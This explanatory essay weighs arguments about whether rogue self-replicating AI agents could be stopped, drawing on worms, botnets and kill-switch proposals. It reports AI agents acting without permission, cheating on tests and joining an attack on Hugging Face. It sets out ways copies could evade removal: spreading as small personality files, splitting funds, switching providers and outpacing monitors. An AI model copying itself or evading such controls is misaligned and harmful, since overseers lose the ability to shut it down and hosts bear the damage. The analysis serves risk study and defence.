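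Defenders may not need to find the last copy either. A few surviving copies can cause another outbreak only if they can still spread faster than defenders remove them. The Slammer worm, for example, survived for well over a decade after it stopped being a serious threat.

### "No centre means no off switch"

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that strong AI systems run on many computers, so unplugging one machine would not shut them down. A rogue AI could presumably also do without a central server, as peer-to-peer botnets do.

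Yet defenders took over GameOver Zeus's peer-to-peer network in 2014 and Sality's in August 2026. In Sality's case, CrowdStrike put false entries into the lists that infected machines used to find one another. AI copies that communicated would have a similar weakness, although they might be better at spotting impostors. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also came to depend on a few coordinators. Their activity dropped sharply after many of their runs ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues had identified, though the attack had also stopped producing useful results.

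Copies of an AI with no central controller still need electricity, hardware and accounts, which other people control. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop running without a valid licence. An owner could then disable an AI without finding the program.

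Both ideas have large gaps. MuleSoft's switch can block only the credentials it manages, so it would do little about an agent on somebody else's computer. The chip proposal would require countries with access to advanced chips to coordinate, and its licences would not affect chips already in use without them. The think tank also says that existing versions of the technology need better protection against tampering. There would therefore be several possible ways to shut down a rogue AI, but no single organization could use them all.

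### "An alarmed world would clean up quickly"

Optimists make this assumption. People reacted very quickly to the Morris worm, and a rogue AI would cause far more alarm. In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional variation on the *AI 2027* scenario, rogue AIs start spreading in mid-2026 and the resulting crises push rival countries to cooperate. Some forum writers have hoped for an early outbreak of incompetent replicators, because it would warn the public while the danger was still small.

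Conficker is the obvious counterexample. Alarm helped a few organizations block its domains, but cleanup depended on millions of owners and took years.

Governments might not know whom to act against, either. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants found they needed to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response. Even finding out what agents have done can take time. On 9 September 2026, Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that outside researchers had found more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had acted without permission.

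If ordinary methods failed, governments would have few good options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialized AI built to fight the rogue one. The first two would also harm the general public. Segerie argued that a long internet shutdown would starve cities, because food deliveries depend on the internet, and that some copies of the AI might survive anyway.

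The best reply for the optimists is that AI needs different machines from the ones Conficker infected. If most copies ran on rented GPUs, a few cloud companies could switch them off without waiting for millions of households to act. A model small enough to run on television boxes would remove that advantage, which is why Zhou and Freeman's experiments with cheap devices matter.

Defenders also have AI, and Rohlf expected it to help them much more than attackers. Axios reports that OpenAI now uses an AI monitor to alert staff, who must pause an agent's activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's monitoring did less well in a test that ran 40 simulated attacks ten times each. It missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only 8 every time.

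These monitors watch agents on the companies' own systems, where defenders can read what an agent is doing and stop it. If an agent were running on a stranger's computer, defenders would first have to find it.

### "A replicator must want to survive"

A program spreads if it makes copies faster than they disappear, whether or not it has a desire to live. Slammer and Tierra's programs spread without one. A person can write a program to copy itself or instruct it to, so software's lack of a desire to live, which people sometimes cite, is not a good reason to dismiss rogue replication.

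An AI agent could also copy itself to help achieve some other goal. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that an agent might take extra computing power without permission because developers train models to pursue their tasks very aggressively, by any available means. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. Rohlf doubts that AI will seek power, but thought an agent might copy itself to protect its work from hardware failures.

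Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face volunteered for experiments that would give the others information but might make them fail their own tasks. They evidently did not need a strong drive for self-preservation to take part in a large and harmful project.

Having a goal still affects how hard a replicator is to stop. An agent pursuing a task can look for a way around a new defence, unlike a program that copies itself without any goal, but the agent may have no reason to continue once the task is finished. Unprompted attempts to replicate seem to be rare, so the immediate danger may come more from what people tell agents to do.

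### "Copies will evolve to resist removal"

Segerie expected selection to favour rogue AIs that preserve themselves, and he cited the programs in Avida that "played dead" during a test and so escaped deletion.

However, selection needs inherited differences, and exact copies of model weights have none. Worms and botnets spent decades under pressure from antivirus software without evolving by themselves, because their copies did not vary in useful ways. Avida's programs also took little compute to copy and went through many generations, while a large AI model that needs half an hour and a rack of GPUs to reproduce would go through far fewer.

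Agents could make up for this by changing themselves deliberately. They can edit their instructions and notes, and an agent that worked out why an earlier copy had failed might make a useful change in one attempt. Such changes can spread without changes to the weights. Most lineages might still die out, because an agent can also make itself worse.

One forum participant compared partial removal to an unfinished course of antibiotics, and argued against any measure that would not reliably eliminate every replicator within its reach. This goes too far, because a partial measure can still reduce harm and slow growth, as the incomplete block on version C of Conficker did. But the warning is reasonable when agents can observe a defence and learn to avoid it, especially if defenders relax after the visible copies disappear.

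### Personality self-replicators

Most of the objections about size and hardware assume that an AI has to copy its weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post from early 2026, describes agents that would not need to. Its main example is OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness. Each OpenClaw agent differs from the others in a small set of text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, that contain its instructions and personality. The harness is free to download, and the model the agent uses runs on a company's servers.

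Such an agent could replicate just by copying its text files to another computer and starting the harness there. The files are about 130 times the size of Slammer, but the 119-gigabyte model is more than two million times the size of the files. The post gives a harmless example in which a woman tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server, and it does so while she sleeps. Replication becomes dangerous if nobody supervises the copies and they make more.

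Because copies are so cheap, these agents could multiply even if they were less reliable than a worm. A commenter on the post imagined a parent agent with enough money for 500 million tokens. It could give all the money to one copy or split it among 100, enough for 5 million tokens each. If a scammer emptied one copy's account, the other 99 could continue.

The post's author compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which includes scams, spam and wasted computing power, and sees little risk of catastrophe. The author also credits Black and colleagues, whose RepliBench covered agents of this kind in 2025. In a later comment, the author put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20 percent, excluding scams started by people. The commenter who described the 100 copies gave even odds that such a replicator would appear by the end of the year.

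Others were less worried about the agents of early 2026. One user reported that an OpenClaw agent constantly asked for permission and needed a leading model that was expensive to run. The user expected the danger to grow once open-weight models caught up with the best commercial models of that time, which might take six to nine months.

### What providers could cut off

Every copy of an agent that uses a company's model depends on a central server, a weakness that peer-to-peer botnets were designed to avoid. The company that owns the server can cooperate with defenders. The post discusses several organizations that could act.

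| Who could act | What they could cut off | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Access to the model | A copy may switch to another provider or an open-weight model |
| Hosting companies | The server running a copy | Somebody has to find the server, and the host has to cooperate |
| Payment companies | Cards and accounts | Cryptocurrency is harder to block |
| Security researchers | Copies that rely on a flawed harness | Developers may fix the flaw first |
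| Internet providers | Network traffic | They have to distinguish it from legitimate traffic |

The model providers have the most power, because only a few companies offered models good enough for long independent tasks when the post appeared. If only one company blocked an agent, the agent might just switch to a competitor's model, so the providers would have to share information, as the registries did against Conficker.

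They would also have to recognize the agents. The author notes that providers already process tens of trillions of tokens a day, and legitimate agents also rent servers, open accounts and run without supervision. If one account in 100,000 belonged to a rogue agent, a detector that caught 99 percent of rogue accounts and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the others would flag about 100 innocent accounts for every rogue one. Providers could check flagged accounts before blocking them, but this would take staff and time, during which a replicator could make more copies.

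Cutting off an agent's money has similar limits. A commenter objected that cryptocurrency payments leave a public trail, so an agent would struggle to hide where its money came from. But tracing a payment does not stop it, and the post's author was unsure how hard it would be to shut down a cryptocurrency token completely.

Another commenter proposed defensive agents that would spread through the same environment like an immune system. The author doubted they would do well, because they would have to use resources for useful work while their rivals only had to survive and spread. The defensive agents might also change in harmful ways, though agents that did not copy themselves would avoid this problem.

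Model providers will lose much of their power to stop these agents if open-weight models become good enough to run them, because a company cannot cut off other people's copies of a model it has released. Defenders would then have to find the computers running the model. The agents would again depend on powerful hardware, but one powerful computer could serve many small agents elsewhere. One open-weight model, GLM-5.2, has already directed a worm in Anthropic's spreading test.
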